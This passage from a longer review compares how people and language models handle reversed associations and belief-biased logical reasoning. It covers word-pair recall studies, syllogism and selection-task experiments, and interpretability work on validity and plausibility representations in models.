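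Some experiments did find asymmetry. *Associative Asymmetry in S-R vs R-S Recall of Double-Function Lists* (1965) used lists in which every item came first in one pair and second in another, so that people practised producing all of them equally. Backward recall was still significantly poorer. In 1966, however, Leonard Horowitz and colleagues found symmetry with similar lists. In 1970, Wollen, Fox and Lowry showed one pair per second and had people read the words aloud, which left little opportunity for silent rehearsal. Partway through learning, people tested forwards remembered more than people tested backwards. The size of the asymmetry also depends on the material. In an experiment that followed pairs through several stages of learning, backward associations between nouns were 85% to 92% as strong as forward ones in the later stages, but those between nonsense syllables levelled off at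 about half the forward strength.

Memory may also work differently for words that are already related in meaning. The Psychonomic Society's *Why we don't serve "cheese and macaroni"* describes a 2019 study by Popov and colleagues, who concluded that people remember the forward and backward connections between related words separately and can strengthen each on its own. Human memory is therefore not always symmetric. But the asymmetries in Kahana's review were typically below 10%, and many depended more on the words themselves than on the order in which people studied them. For example, nouns are better cues than adjectives whichever comes first.

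### Symbols

A word works as a symbol only if people can use it in both directions, from the word to the thing and from the thing to the word. The psychologist Murray Sidman developed a way to test for this without relying on language. In a matching task, the participant sees a sample, such as a picture, and earns a reward for choosing the right item from several others, such as a printed word. Suppose someone learns to choose B when shown A, and C when shown B. Sidman and William Tailby proposed in 1982 that A, B and C have become equivalent for that person only if the person also passes these tests without further training:

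| Test | What the person must do |
|---|---|
| Reflexivity | Match A to A |
| Symmetry | Choose A when shown B |
| Transitivity | Choose C when shown A |

In mathematics, these properties define an equivalence relation, such as identity. Choosing A when shown C requires both symmetry and transitivity.

Other animals easily learn the original matches but usually fail the symmetry test. *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference* (van Kerkoerle, Pape and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 20 baboons learned to pair shapes with more than 80% accuracy. When the experimenters reversed the order, accuracy fell to 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. The baboons then learned the correct reversed pairs slightly faster than incorrect ones, so they may have kept some trace of the reverse link. Even the chimpanzee Ai, who learned Arabic numerals and symbols for colours and objects,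 initially needed training in both directions.

Exceptions include a well-trained California sea lion and a beluga whale, which reversed new associations without separate training. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues suggest that extensive practice with two-way associations may have taught such animals to reverse new ones. If so, the practice had an effect like that of the many two-way examples in Wang and Sun's experiment with language models.

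A survey found that nearly all demonstrations of symmetry in people had either trained the reverse pairing by accident or shown the two stimuli at overlapping times. Navarro and Wasserman (2025), in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, report that people show symmetry even without these aids. *Questioning robustness of a human proto-symbolic capacity* replicated the effect in three experiments with 165 adults, but minor changes to the standard procedure severely disrupted it. People can therefore reverse such associations, but whether they do depends on how they understand the task.

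### Humans and macaques in the scanner

An animal might know the reverse association and still fail to act on it. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues therefore looked for signs of surprise in the brain, using functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood flow. In their main experiment, 31 people and two macaques learned four pairs, each with an object and a spoken nonsense word. Two pairs always began with the object and two with the word, so neither order was strange in itself. The initial training was 24 trials a day for three days.

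In the scanner, participants saw and heard four types of trial. In the examples, training had always presented object 1 before word 1 and object 2 before word 2.

| Type of trial | Example | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Trained order, correct pair | Object 1, then word 1 | 70% |
| Trained order, wrong pair | Object 1, then word 2 | 10% |
| Reverse order, correct pair | Word 1, then object 1 | 10% |
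| Reverse order, wrong pair | Word 2, then object 1 | 10% |

A stronger response to wrong pairs in the trained order shows that the participant has learned the association, and in the reverse order it suggests that the association also works backwards. Correct and wrong reversed pairs were equally frequent, so participants couldn't learn the right answer during the test.

In people, wrong pairs produced a stronger response in both orders, across a wide network of frontal, parietal and temporal areas that included areas not used for language. The macaques showed no effect after the initial training. After two more weeks and about 960 further presentations of each pair, they responded more strongly to wrong pairs in the trained order, mainly in visual areas, but not in the reverse order. The difference between the two orders was statistically significant in some of these areas, which is stronger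 evidence of an asymmetry than the lack of a reverse effect alone.

Nonsense words may not have suited macaques, so the researchers repeated the experiment with abstract shapes as labels. To hold the macaques' attention, they also made some objects predict a larger reward. Three macaques, one of which had taken part before, now learned the pairs within the three days, but still in only one direction. In 24 new human participants, the effect was weaker than with spoken words but again appeared in both orders.

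Van Kerkoerle and colleagues found no brain area with a significant difference between the two orders, but this doesn't establish their conclusion that people "fully" reverse the associations, because the study could have missed a small difference. When 21 of the participants rated how often they had seen each pair, they rated correct reversed pairs slightly lower than pairs in the trained order, but much higher than wrong pairs.

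The comparison between species is less secure than the human result. The journal eLife, in its assessment of *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*, calls the human evidence "solid" and the macaque evidence "necessarily incomplete", partly because the two species differ so much in experience. The human adults had used words and digits all their lives, and the study included only four macaques. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues reply that in an earlier study from their laboratory, infants of four to five months, who have little experience of symbols, showed surprise in both orders.

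The surprise in reverse order also has a simpler explanation than recall of the object from the word. Someone who hears word 2 and then sees object 1 could recall word 1 from the object, in the trained direction, and notice that it differs from the word they heard. Language models can pass reversed multiple-choice questions in a similar way, by starting from each option, and Sidman's symmetry test also supplies the options. This explanation makes the macaques' failure more striking, because they had learned the forward association and still showed no reaction to the mismatch. But the human result doesn't prove that people could have produced the object from the word unaided.

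A tendency to reverse associations is also different from following a rule of logic. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues point out that if A regularly comes before B, inferring from B that A was probably present is a fallacy, because B may also occur without A. The tendency is useful for names, which apply in both directions, but misleading for many causes and their effects.

### The fair comparison

Recalling word pairs is the fairest human comparison for a model fine-tuned on isolated sentences. In both cases the learner sees two items in a fixed order and must later produce one when given the other, with no list of options. The match isn't exact, because Kahana's students knew he might test them in either direction and saw both words on the screen together.

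People can also rehearse a fact in both orders after reading it. Someone who reads that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* may think, "So the director of that film is Barrington", and so practise the reverse direction. Ordinary fine-tuning includes no such step. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues in effect added it by having a model write out reversals of its own training data. Part of the human advantage may therefore come from what people do while studying rather than from how the brain stores a pair. The forward advantage that Wollen and colleagues found when they limited rehearsal fits this explanation, though silent restatement is unlikely to explain the infants' responses.

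People sometimes know a fact but fail to recall it in reverse. Someone who can name Tom Cruise's mother might well not remember who "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" is. Such lapses don't establish a human reversal curse, because people also forget in the direction they learned. Kahana's students missed about 43% of the words on their first test in both directions, whereas GPT-3 recalled nearly all the description-first facts in the trained order and almost none in reverse. Berglund and colleagues wrote that they did not know of "such stark ordering effects in humans", and the experiments on word pairs support them.

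## Content effects in people and language models

People reverse learned pairs far more reliably than language models do, but they make many of the same mistakes when judging arguments. Psychologists have reported belief bias since at least 1928, though many early studies used badly worded problems or found only weak effects. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) measured it under tighter controls in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, and researchers studying language models have borrowed their design.

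### Belief bias in people

Evans and colleagues wrote their syllogisms so that the same words could produce every combination of validity and believability. For example, the premises "No cigarettes are inexpensive" and "Some addictive things are inexpensive" imply that some addictive things are not cigarettes, which is believable. They do not imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, which is hard to believe. If the premises are instead "No addictive things are inexpensive" and "Some cigarettes are inexpensive", the unbelievable conclusion follows and the believable one does not.

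The participants were students at Plymouth Polytechnic. Most read the premises in a short prose passage. They had to assume that everything in it was true and decide whether the conclusion necessarily followed. The table shows how often they accepted the conclusion, and its last row weights each experiment by its number of participants.

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
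|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (24 people) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| Second (64 people) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| Third (32 people) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |
| Average | 89% | 56% | 71% | 10% |

On average, the students accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid arguments with unbelievable ones. Validity also raised acceptance, by 46 percentage points when the conclusion was unbelievable but by only 18 when it was believable. Lampinen and colleagues cite a 90% acceptance rate for invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but that figure fits only the first and smallest experiment. In the other two, the rate was about two thirds.

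Revlin, Leirer and colleagues (1980) had argued in *The belief-bias effect in formal reasoning* that people mostly apply rational rules to their own reading of the premises, and found that this explained 80% of the decisions in one experiment. Someone who reads "all A are B" as also meaning "all B are A" can reason correctly from there and still give the wrong answer. Evans and colleagues therefore used only premises of the forms "no A are B" and "some A are B", which remain true when reversed. The bias also remained when students saw the premises without the surrounding prose, and when the instructions stressed answering "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion logically followed. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, found it again in 157 people, who were slower and less accurate when validity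 and believability conflicted.

Validity matters less when the conclusion is believable, possibly because people accept a conclusion they agree with and check the logic only if they disagree. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues call this account selective scrutiny in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. Another possibility, which they call misinterpreted necessity, is that people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. The premises of the invalid syllogisms neither proved the conclusion nor contradicted it, so someone unsure of the requirement might go by belief. The materials may also have contributed, since people rated the believable conclusions near the top of a seven-point scale but the unbelievable ones only about a point below its middle.

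Evans and colleagues got some evidence about these explanations by having 48 of the students think aloud. On about 40% of the problems, the students mentioned the conclusion but neither premise. If they had been checking the logic mainly when they disbelieved the conclusion, this share should have been much lower for unbelievable conclusions, but it was 38%, compared with 43% for believable ones. Students who worked from the premises to the conclusion were less biased, but they still accepted 54% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, compared with 73% among those who mentioned only the conclusion.

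### Worse reasoning or a lower threshold

Psychologists also disagree about whether belief makes people reason worse or only makes them more willing to answer "valid". Klauer, Musch and Naumer (2000) held that belief affects the reasoning itself. Dubé, Rotello and Heit (2010) concluded that belief bias is a response bias, meaning that people distinguish valid from invalid arguments equally well whether or not they believe the conclusion, but are more willing to call an argument valid when they do.

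The 18-point and 46-point differences seem to favour the first view, but they don't settle the matter. Suppose that every argument strikes a person as more or less strong, and that the person answers "valid" when this strength exceeds some threshold. Let the strengths of invalid arguments follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of valid arguments one with mean 1.54 and standard deviation 1.71. Two thresholds then reproduce all four averages:

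| Conclusion | Threshold | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | −0.55 | 89% | 71% |
| Unbelievable | 1.28 | 56% | 10% |

In this calculation, belief changes only the threshold. The good fit is not evidence for the model, because the model has four adjustable numbers and only four results to match. If both distributions had the same spread, a change of threshold could not produce these averages, and people would be worse at telling valid from invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable. Choosing between the two views requires more than yes-or-no answers. Confidence ratings help because they show how many valid and invalid arguments a person would accept at several thresholds.

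### The selection task

Peter Wason's selection task (1968) tests whether people can work out what would break a rule. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Participants choose which cards to turn over to check whether the rule is true. Another version has the same logical structure, but its rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and its cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16.

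| Card | Turn it over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| D (beer) | Yes | A number other than 3 (an age under 21) would break the rule |
| F (soda) | No | The rule applies only to cards with a D (people drinking alcohol) |
| 3 (25) | No | No letter (drink) on the other side could break the rule |
| 7 (16) | Yes | A D (beer) on the other side would break the rule |

With letters and numbers, most people correctly choose D, but many more also choose 3 than 7. They seem to be testing the converse, "if 3 then D", when they should test the contrapositive, "if not 3 then not D". Even after Wason explained that the converse does not follow, very few people got the whole answer right. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) mentions a study in which even mathematics students and academic mathematicians scored below 50%. Many more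 people choose correctly when the rule is about drinking. But the improvement depends on the rule, and several studies have found poor performance with rules that seem just as plausible.

Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater have argued that the usual wrong answer is a sensible way to gather information. For example, suppose 10% of the cards in a large pack have a D and 20% have a 3, and a person thinks it equally likely that the rule holds and that letters and numbers are unrelated. If the rule holds, half the cards with a 3 have a D on the back, compared with 10% if letters and numbers are unrelated. For cards without a 3, the figures are 0% and 10%. Because that difference is smaller, turning over a 3 is the better test. It reduces the person's uncertainty by 0.15 bits on average, compared with 0.05 for a 7. A D gives 0.61 bits and an F gives 0.01, so people usually choose the two most informative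 cards.

This explains why choosing the 3 could serve people well elsewhere, but the choice is still wrong in Wason's task, which concerns four particular cards, because nothing on the back of the 3 could break the rule. The account also fits the drinking version, since someone looking for underage drinkers has no reason to check people aged 25.

### The same problems for people and models

Lampinen and colleagues tested only language models in the first version of their study, in 2022. For the later versions, they revised the problems and also gave them to people. They wrote new problems throughout because the classic ones appear in online articles and course materials, so a model could have memorised the answers.

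The easiest of their three tasks asked for a single inference about a comparison, such as "If seas are smaller than puddles, then puddles are...", and the options were "smaller than seas" and "bigger than seas". The second asked whether syllogisms were valid, using twelve sets of four arguments. The arguments in each set shared three terms, combined in the same four ways as in the cigarette example. The third was the selection task, with about a dozen realistic rules ("if the clients are going skydiving then they must have a parachute") and a dozen arbitrary ones ("if the cards have a plural word then they must have a positive emotion"). Each answer had to name exactly two cards, so a random choice would be right one time in six.

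The human participants were 625 people recruited online in the UK and another 360 who could earn a 50-pence bonus for solving the selection task. The models were Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters; the medium and large versions of Google's PaLM 2; Flan-PaLM 2, which is the large version further trained to follow instructions; and OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

People and models were nearly always right on the comparisons, and content had no statistically significant effect on the accuracy of either. Scores this high leave little room for an effect to show.

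On the syllogisms, people and all five models were more accurate when validity and believability agreed. For three of the models, the regressions that Lampinen and colleagues report imply these accuracies:

| Model | Validity and believability agree | Validity and believability conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 75% | 44% |
| PaLM 2, medium | 85% | 27% |
| Flan-PaLM 2 | 92% | 50% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the medium PaLM 2 gave the answer that matched belief rather than logic most of the time. People, GPT-3.5 and the two larger PaLM 2 models also showed the pattern that Evans and colleagues had found. They tended to accept any argument with a believable conclusion, and validity affected their answers more when the conclusion was unbelievable. Chinchilla and the medium PaLM 2 did not show this pattern, because believability affected their answers about equally for valid and invalid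 arguments.

On the selection task, people, Chinchilla, the large PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 did significantly better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. The other two models showed the same tendency, but it fell just short of significance. Most of the models did better than the people, who overall did not do significantly better than chance. Only the slowest 15% of participants, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance, and only with realistic rules. For a typical rule, this group's accuracy, as estimated by the regressions, was about 38% with realistic content and 16% with arbitrary content, compared with about 12% and 8% for everyone else.

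### Confidence and errors

Lampinen and colleagues measured a model's confidence as the gap in probability between its two most probable answers. Models were less confident when the correct conclusion went against common belief, even on the easy comparisons, where their accuracy showed no such effect. They were also more confident on the comparisons and syllogisms that people answered quickly. This link remained after the researchers accounted for problem type and whether the model was right, although it was barely significant for syllogisms. The researchers found no such link on the selection task.

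The same individual comparisons and syllogisms also tended to be hard for both people and models. On the selection task, however, people and models made different mistakes. The most common human error was to choose the two cards the rule mentions, D and 3 in Wason's version. People also chose both letters or both numbers surprisingly often. Models made both errors less often, but were more likely than people to choose the equivalent of F and a number card.

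Some of this difference may come from the test format. People clicked on one card at a time and could change their minds, whereas the models had to choose between complete answers, each naming two cards. The models' errors also depended on how the researchers scored the answers, and under one scoring method the errors sometimes looked more like people's.

### What the controls rule out

Lampinen and colleagues did not let the models write freely in the main tests. They compared the probabilities of the listed answers, which raises the problem that a model may favour the phrase "this argument is valid" whatever the question. For syllogisms and the selection task they therefore scored each answer by how much the question raised its probability:

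score(answer) = log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | instructions alone)

Suppose a model gives "valid" a probability of 0.8 and "invalid" 0.2 after the instructions alone, and adding the question changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. "Valid" is still more probable, but the corrected score treats "invalid" as the model's choice because the question doubled its probability.

The correction might have created the content effects, so the researchers repeated the tests with raw probabilities. Several models then answered "valid" to every syllogism. Those whose answers varied still favoured believable conclusions, and on the selection task, every model that beat chance still did better with realistic rules. The scoring method therefore greatly affects the models' scores but not the direction of the content effects.

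Syllogisms made of invented words have content that supports neither answer. On these, people and models were slightly biased towards answering "valid", and GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla gave that answer almost regardless of the logic. Some of the tendency to accept invalid arguments is therefore not due to belief. Nonsense words are a less clean control for the selection task. Nobody can tell whether an invented word fits an invented category, so the researchers had to use rules such as "if the cards have less gluff, then they have more caft", which changes the inferences involved.

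The instructions, which the researchers had written to match those for people, could also have affected the results. Removing them made little difference in most cases, but Chinchilla then showed a much stronger content effect on the comparisons, so the absence of an effect on that task is partly due to the prompt. The prompt might also not have made clear what the harder tasks required. However, adding five solved examples to Chinchilla's prompt only slightly reduced the effect on syllogisms, and it increased the effect on the selection task because the examples helped more with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones.

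Realistic rules might be easier only because models can more easily tell which cards fit them. To check this, Lampinen and colleagues asked Chinchilla questions such as whether "surgeon" or "janitor" better matched "work as a doctor", and it did about equally well whether the parts came from realistic or arbitrary rules. When the researchers joined halves of different realistic rules, as in "if they are doctors, then they must have a parachute", the models still scored well above chance, and the PaLM 2 models did even better than with the original rules. Scores dropped to near chance when a rule contradicted common sense, for example by requiring skydivers to have a wetsuit. Familiar subject matter seems to help even when the rule as a whole makes no sense, provided the rule does not contradict common sense.

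When Chinchilla was given the premises and a list of all the possible conclusions, it picked the valid one far more often than chance and showed less bias than when it judged one argument at a time. Trippas, Verde and Handley (2014) had also found less bias in people who chose between a valid and an invalid argument. A general readiness to answer "valid" cannot affect such a choice, so both results suggest that part of the bias comes from the threshold for giving that answer. Some bias remained, perhaps because a plausible conclusion was still more attractive than the others on the list.

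### Copied errors or useful expectations

Lampinen and colleagues propose two ways a model could acquire content effects. It may copy them from the faulty arguments in its training text, which people wrote. Or it may develop them independently because most of what people write is believable. A model that assigns higher probability to believable statements will predict most text better, but the same tendency misleads it when a problem's premise is that puddles are bigger than seas. People may be in a similar position, since they mostly reason about familiar situations and their beliefs about those situations are mostly true.

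The study can't separate the two origins, and both may contribute to the bias. On the selection task, the models made fewer of the typical human errors and solved more of the problems, which is a weak reason to doubt that they simply copy people. But they could have learned from the correct solutions to logic problems that training text also includes. The researchers suggest changing the training data to find out. If a model learned only from sound reasoning about ordinary subjects and still favoured believable conclusions, it could not have copied the bias.

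Either origin would explain content effects in all three tasks, whereas psychologists have often proposed a separate explanation for each. Leda Cosmides, for example, attributed the advantage of social rules in the selection task to reasoning abilities that evolved for social exchange. Language models show a similar advantage without that evolutionary history, so learning from text is enough to produce the pattern, though her explanation could still be correct for people.

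The results also bear on a common theory of belief bias in people. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* describes contemporary theories as dual-process accounts, which explain the bias by the interplay of two kinds of thinking, one driven by belief. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a single network with no separate system for manipulating symbols can produce both biased and logical answers, depending on the problem and the prompt.

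### Other inference rules

Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, extended the work to nine patterns of inference. They started from nested categories, such as Siamese cats, cats and felines, and built true statements ("all Siamese cats are cats") and false ones ("all cats are Siamese cats"). They inserted these statements into each pattern, so a conclusion could be true or false in reality whether or not it followed from the premises. They tested eleven models on these problems and on five existing datasets, telling the models to rely only on the premises and reason step by step.

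Average accuracy over the six datasets was 72% when the content agreed with the facts and 58% when it conflicted with them. On the new problems, the gap varied greatly from one rule to another:

| Rule | Form | Gap in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | If P then Q; P; so Q | Minimal |
| Hypothetical syllogism | If P then Q; if Q then R; so if P then R | Minimal |
| Disjunctive syllogism | P or Q; not P; so Q | About 32 points |
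| Destructive dilemma | If P then Q; if R then S; not Q or not S; so not P or not R | More than 30 points |

Joishy and colleagues connect the large gaps with negation. The models were also less accurate overall on patterns with negation, averaging about 74% against 84% on the others, so belief may have more influence wherever a model is weaker at the logic. Length alone did not widen the gap, since adding intermediate steps to the "if... then" problems left it roughly the same.

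These gaps were measured only on valid arguments. A model that was less likely to answer "valid" whenever a conclusion was false would lose accuracy on valid arguments with false conclusions and gain it on invalid ones, so the gaps don't show that the models followed the logic less well. Some of the other datasets also test whether a model will accept a text that contradicts its stored knowledge, which is a broader question than how it handles a fixed logical form.

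Joishy and colleagues believe that models can do the logic but fail to set their knowledge aside. To address this, they asked a model whether the conclusion, or an important premise, was true in reality before giving it the problem. This reduced the average gap from 14 points to 7 and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. Putting the question and the problem in a single prompt brought no improvement.

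## How plausibility enters a model's judgement of validity

Researchers can't tell from a model's answers alone how a conclusion's plausibility comes to affect the model's verdict on an argument, so they have examined and altered its activations, the numbers that each layer computes as the model reads a text. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, propose that models represent validity and plausibility in much the same way and therefore confuse them.

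### A score for the content effect

Bertolazzi and colleagues built 1,280 syllogisms from the 64 possible pairs of premises and ten sets of nested categories, such as Labradors, dogs and canines. Each combination appears once with a conclusion that is true in the real world ("Some dogs are canines") and once with a false one ("Some dogs are cats"). A valid conclusion exists for 27 of the 64 pairs, so about 42% of the arguments are valid. They told ten models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, to judge each argument by replying only "valid" or "invalid".

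Their content effect score, CE, is the mean of two gaps in accuracy. If A is the accuracy on one group of arguments, then

CE = ½ [A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible) + A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible)]

| Argument and conclusion | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100.00% | 97.33% |
| Valid, implausible | 60.92% | 60.92% |
| Invalid, implausible | 98.04% | 97.06% |
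| Invalid, plausible | 67.50% | 90.83% |
| CE | 0.348 | 0.213 |

For Qwen2.5-32B, the gaps are 39.08 points (100 − 60.92) and 30.54 points (98.04 − 67.50), which average 34.8 points, or 0.348. A model that judged validity purely by plausibility would score 1. The ten models' scores ranged from 0.063 to 0.418.

CE also equals the average rise in how often a model answers "valid" when the conclusion changes from implausible to plausible, so it can be roughly compared with results from people. Students tested by Evans and colleagues accepted valid arguments 33 percentage points more often when the conclusion was believable, and invalid ones 61 points more often. This gives a CE of 0.47, though the students saw different syllogisms from the models. CE doesn't measure logical ability, since a model that called every argument valid would score 0. It also can't distinguish worse reasoning from a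 lower threshold for answering "valid".

### A direction for "valid" and a direction for "plausible"

To find how a model represents validity, Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded its activations at the last token before its answer. They averaged the activations for all the arguments the model called valid, did the same for those it called invalid, and subtracted one average from the other:

v(validity) = mean(called valid) − mean(called invalid)

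They used the model's own verdicts, whether or not these were correct, because they wanted to capture what the model treats as valid rather than what is logically valid. They then took 1,056 conclusions from the original dataset and asked the model whether each one, as a separate statement, was true in the real world. They subtracted the average for "false" from the average for "true" to get a plausibility vector. Each layer has its own pair of vectors.

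Researchers can use either the validity vector or the plausibility vector as a steering vector, a direction added to a model's activations to push its answer one way. Bertolazzi and colleagues added the validity vector when the model had answered "invalid" and subtracted it when the model had answered "valid". This changed almost no answers in the early layers but reversed nearly all of them in some late layers. The plausibility vector had the same effect on judgements of truth.

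The researchers compared the two vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose a model's activations consisted of only two numbers. If the validity vector were (5, 0) and the plausibility vector were (3, 4), both would have length 5, so their cosine similarity would be (5 × 3 + 0 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.6. Adding the plausibility vector would move the activations 3 units in the validity direction, 60% as far as adding the validity vector would.

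The measured similarities were close to this example, averaging between 0.53 and 0.64 for Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B. For comparison, Bertolazzi and colleagues extracted vectors for two other either-or questions, whether one term was broader or narrower than another (using the same category words as the syllogisms) and whether a request was harmful. The similarity of these vectors to the validity vector averaged between −0.17 and 0.13.

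The controls rule out the possibility that any two either-or tasks, or any two tasks about dogs and canines, would produce such closely aligned vectors. But neither control involves judging whether something is correct. "Valid" and "true" are both favourable verdicts, and people often use the words interchangeably, so the shared direction might represent general approval rather than plausibility. A control that tests another kind of correctness, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, would help distinguish these explanations.

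### Changing one judgement with the other vector

Bertolazzi and colleagues then added or subtracted the plausibility vector while a model was judging validity, again to push it away from its original answer. In some late layers this reversed most of the verdicts, and the validity vector similarly reversed judgements of truth. Nine of the ten models had at least one layer where using one task's vector on the other task changed more than 75% of answers. In the exception, Qwen3-4B, about half changed.

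This evidence is causal because the researchers altered the activations without changing the question. It shows that shifting the activations in the plausibility direction can change a model's verdict on validity, but not that implausible conclusions normally cause such a shift. A more direct test would remove the plausibility component from the activations while a model judged ordinary arguments, then check whether the content effect disappeared.

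If the alignment matters in ordinary use, models with more closely aligned vectors should have a stronger bias. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this with a regression on 57 results from the ten models, using up to three wordings of the question and two styles of prompt. In one style the model answered directly, and in the other it first wrote out a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning before an answer. The fitted equation was

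CE = −0.260 + 0.557 × similarity + 0.188 (if answering directly)

At a similarity of 0.6, the regression predicts a CE of about 0.26 for direct answers and 0.07 with chain of thought. The coefficient of 0.557 is statistically significant (p = 0.017), but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 1.01, so the strength of the relationship is very uncertain. The regression accounts for repeated measurements of the same model, but ten models from three families are a small sample for a claim about language models in general.

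### Why chain of thought helps

Chain of thought cut the content effect (CE) from 0.348 to 0.096 in Qwen2.5-32B, and from 0.213 to either 0.014 (main text) or 0.017 (appendix) in Qwen3-14B. Yet the validity and plausibility vectors stayed about as similar to each other as before (p = 0.625 for a difference across the models). The validity vector could still change plausibility judgements, and the plausibility vector could still change validity judgements. If the similarity between the vectors produces the content effect, it is puzzling that the effect shrank so much while the similarity remained.

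One possible explanation is that cosine similarity measures only the angle between two directions, not how strongly a model favours one verdict. Suppose a model answers "valid" when a total score is above zero. An argument's invalidity contributes −1 and its plausible conclusion adds 1.5, so the total is 0.5 and the model wrongly answers "valid". If chain of thought strengthens the first contribution to −4, the total is −2.5 and the model correctly answers "invalid". In plots of Qwen2.5-32B's activations, the groups for different answers were tighter and further from the boundary between them after chain of thought, which fits this explanation but doesn't test it.

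A model that has just written "so the conclusion does not follow" may only need to copy that verdict at the last token. Bertolazzi and colleagues examined activations only at that token, and they suggest tracking how the model represents validity and plausibility throughout its written reasoning.

The bias can also appear in a model's chain of thought. Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give the example "All cows are mammals; some mammals are not birds; therefore no birds are cows". The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. A model told to reason step by step and ignore plausibility wrote that "a bird is not a mammal" and declared the argument valid. The argument would be valid with that fact as a premise, so the model's mistake was to use outside knowledge. Maraia and colleagues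 report this pattern consistently where validity and plausibility conflict. Their prompt asked for an answer within a few sentences, which may have limited how much the reasoning could help.

### Steering away from plausibility

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias without having the model write out its reasoning. They averaged a model's activations over the whole validity task, subtracted the average over the plausibility task, and added 1.5 times the difference at one layer while the model judged arguments. They meant this to make the model's state more typical of judging validity and less typical of judging truth.

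| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | CE before | CE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.62% | 82.21% | 0.348 | 0.072 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.54% | 96.70% | 0.213 | 0.043 |

Qwen2.5-32B improved less than the drop in CE suggests. The original accuracy in the table is the plain average of the four groups, and CE is the gap in accuracy between arguments where validity and plausibility agree and those where they conflict. If the steered figures were calculated the same way, accuracy rose from about 64% to 79% on conflicting arguments but fell from 99% to 86% on agreeing ones, so the intervention spread the errors more evenly between the two kinds of argument but removed very few of them.

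Qwen3-14B seems to have improved on both kinds of argument with steering, but its accuracy of 96.70% is identical to the main table's figure for the same model with chain of thought. The appendix gives the chain-of-thought figure as 98.47%. The match could be a coincidence or a copying error. An error is more likely to be in the steering result, because the four group scores in the main table do average 96.70%. The researchers also chose the layer by comparing the results at each one, which tends to overstate how well steering works at the chosen layer.

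### A circuit for completing syllogisms

A steering vector changes a whole layer at once and reveals little about the steps a model takes to reach an answer. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, 2024) looked for those steps in GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI model with 345 million parameters. They gave it texts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and measured whether it assigned a higher probability to C, the correct ending, than to B.

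They focused on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another. They ran the model on a normal argument and on one with a new letter in place of the second B. They then copied activations from the normal run into the altered run, one component at a time, to see which components helped produce the right ending.

Some early heads favour B because "all A are" was followed by B in the first premise. Other heads detect that B has appeared twice. A head in a middle layer then suppresses B, and later heads carry C to the end of the text, where C replaces B as the most likely ending. Kim and colleagues describe this as error correction, which differs from applying an abstract rule about "all".

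Their results for other syllogisms support that description. The four pairs of premises below are logically equivalent, because "some" and "no" statements remain true when their terms are swapped. All four imply that some A are not C.

| Premises | Model prefers C |
|---|---|
| Some B are A. No B are C. | 53% |
| Some B are A. No C are B. | 53% |
| Some A are B. No B are C. | 18% |
| Some A are B. No C are B. | 9% |

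A general rule of inference would treat these arguments alike. Both premises were in GPT-2 Medium's context, yet its answer depended heavily on the order of the terms. This differs from the reversal curse, but in both cases a model fails to treat a statement and its valid reversal as equivalent.

To test the circuit, Kim and colleagues replaced the output of selected heads with an average, which removes the information those heads carry. For arguments made of letters, removing the circuit harmed performance, and keeping only the circuit restored it. The same was true for arguments made of words with true premises, using terms such as "men", "humans" and "mortal". When the premises were false, such as "All people are blond", removing the circuit still harmed performance, but keeping only the circuit did not restore it.

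The result suggests that the model needs something outside the circuit to reach the right answer when the premises are false. Kim and colleagues infer that heads carrying knowledge of the world contaminate the circuit, but if that were all those heads did, switching them off should have helped.

Another test gives better evidence that word meanings affect a step that should depend only on an argument's form. If all pilots are people and all people are blond, the conclusion should end in "blond" rather than "people", whatever word replaces "pilots". When the arguments used letters instead of words, changing the subject made no difference on average to the model's preference for the right ending. With words, it reduced that preference by 0.66 on the model's internal scale, although the spread between arguments was nearly twice as large.

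Similar patterns appeared in larger GPT-2 models and in small models from other families, but the contributions of individual heads became more complex with size. The task also did not require a model to reject an invalid argument. The study therefore shows how one small model completes certain valid syllogisms, but it is only indirect evidence of how a modern chatbot comes to accept an invalid one.

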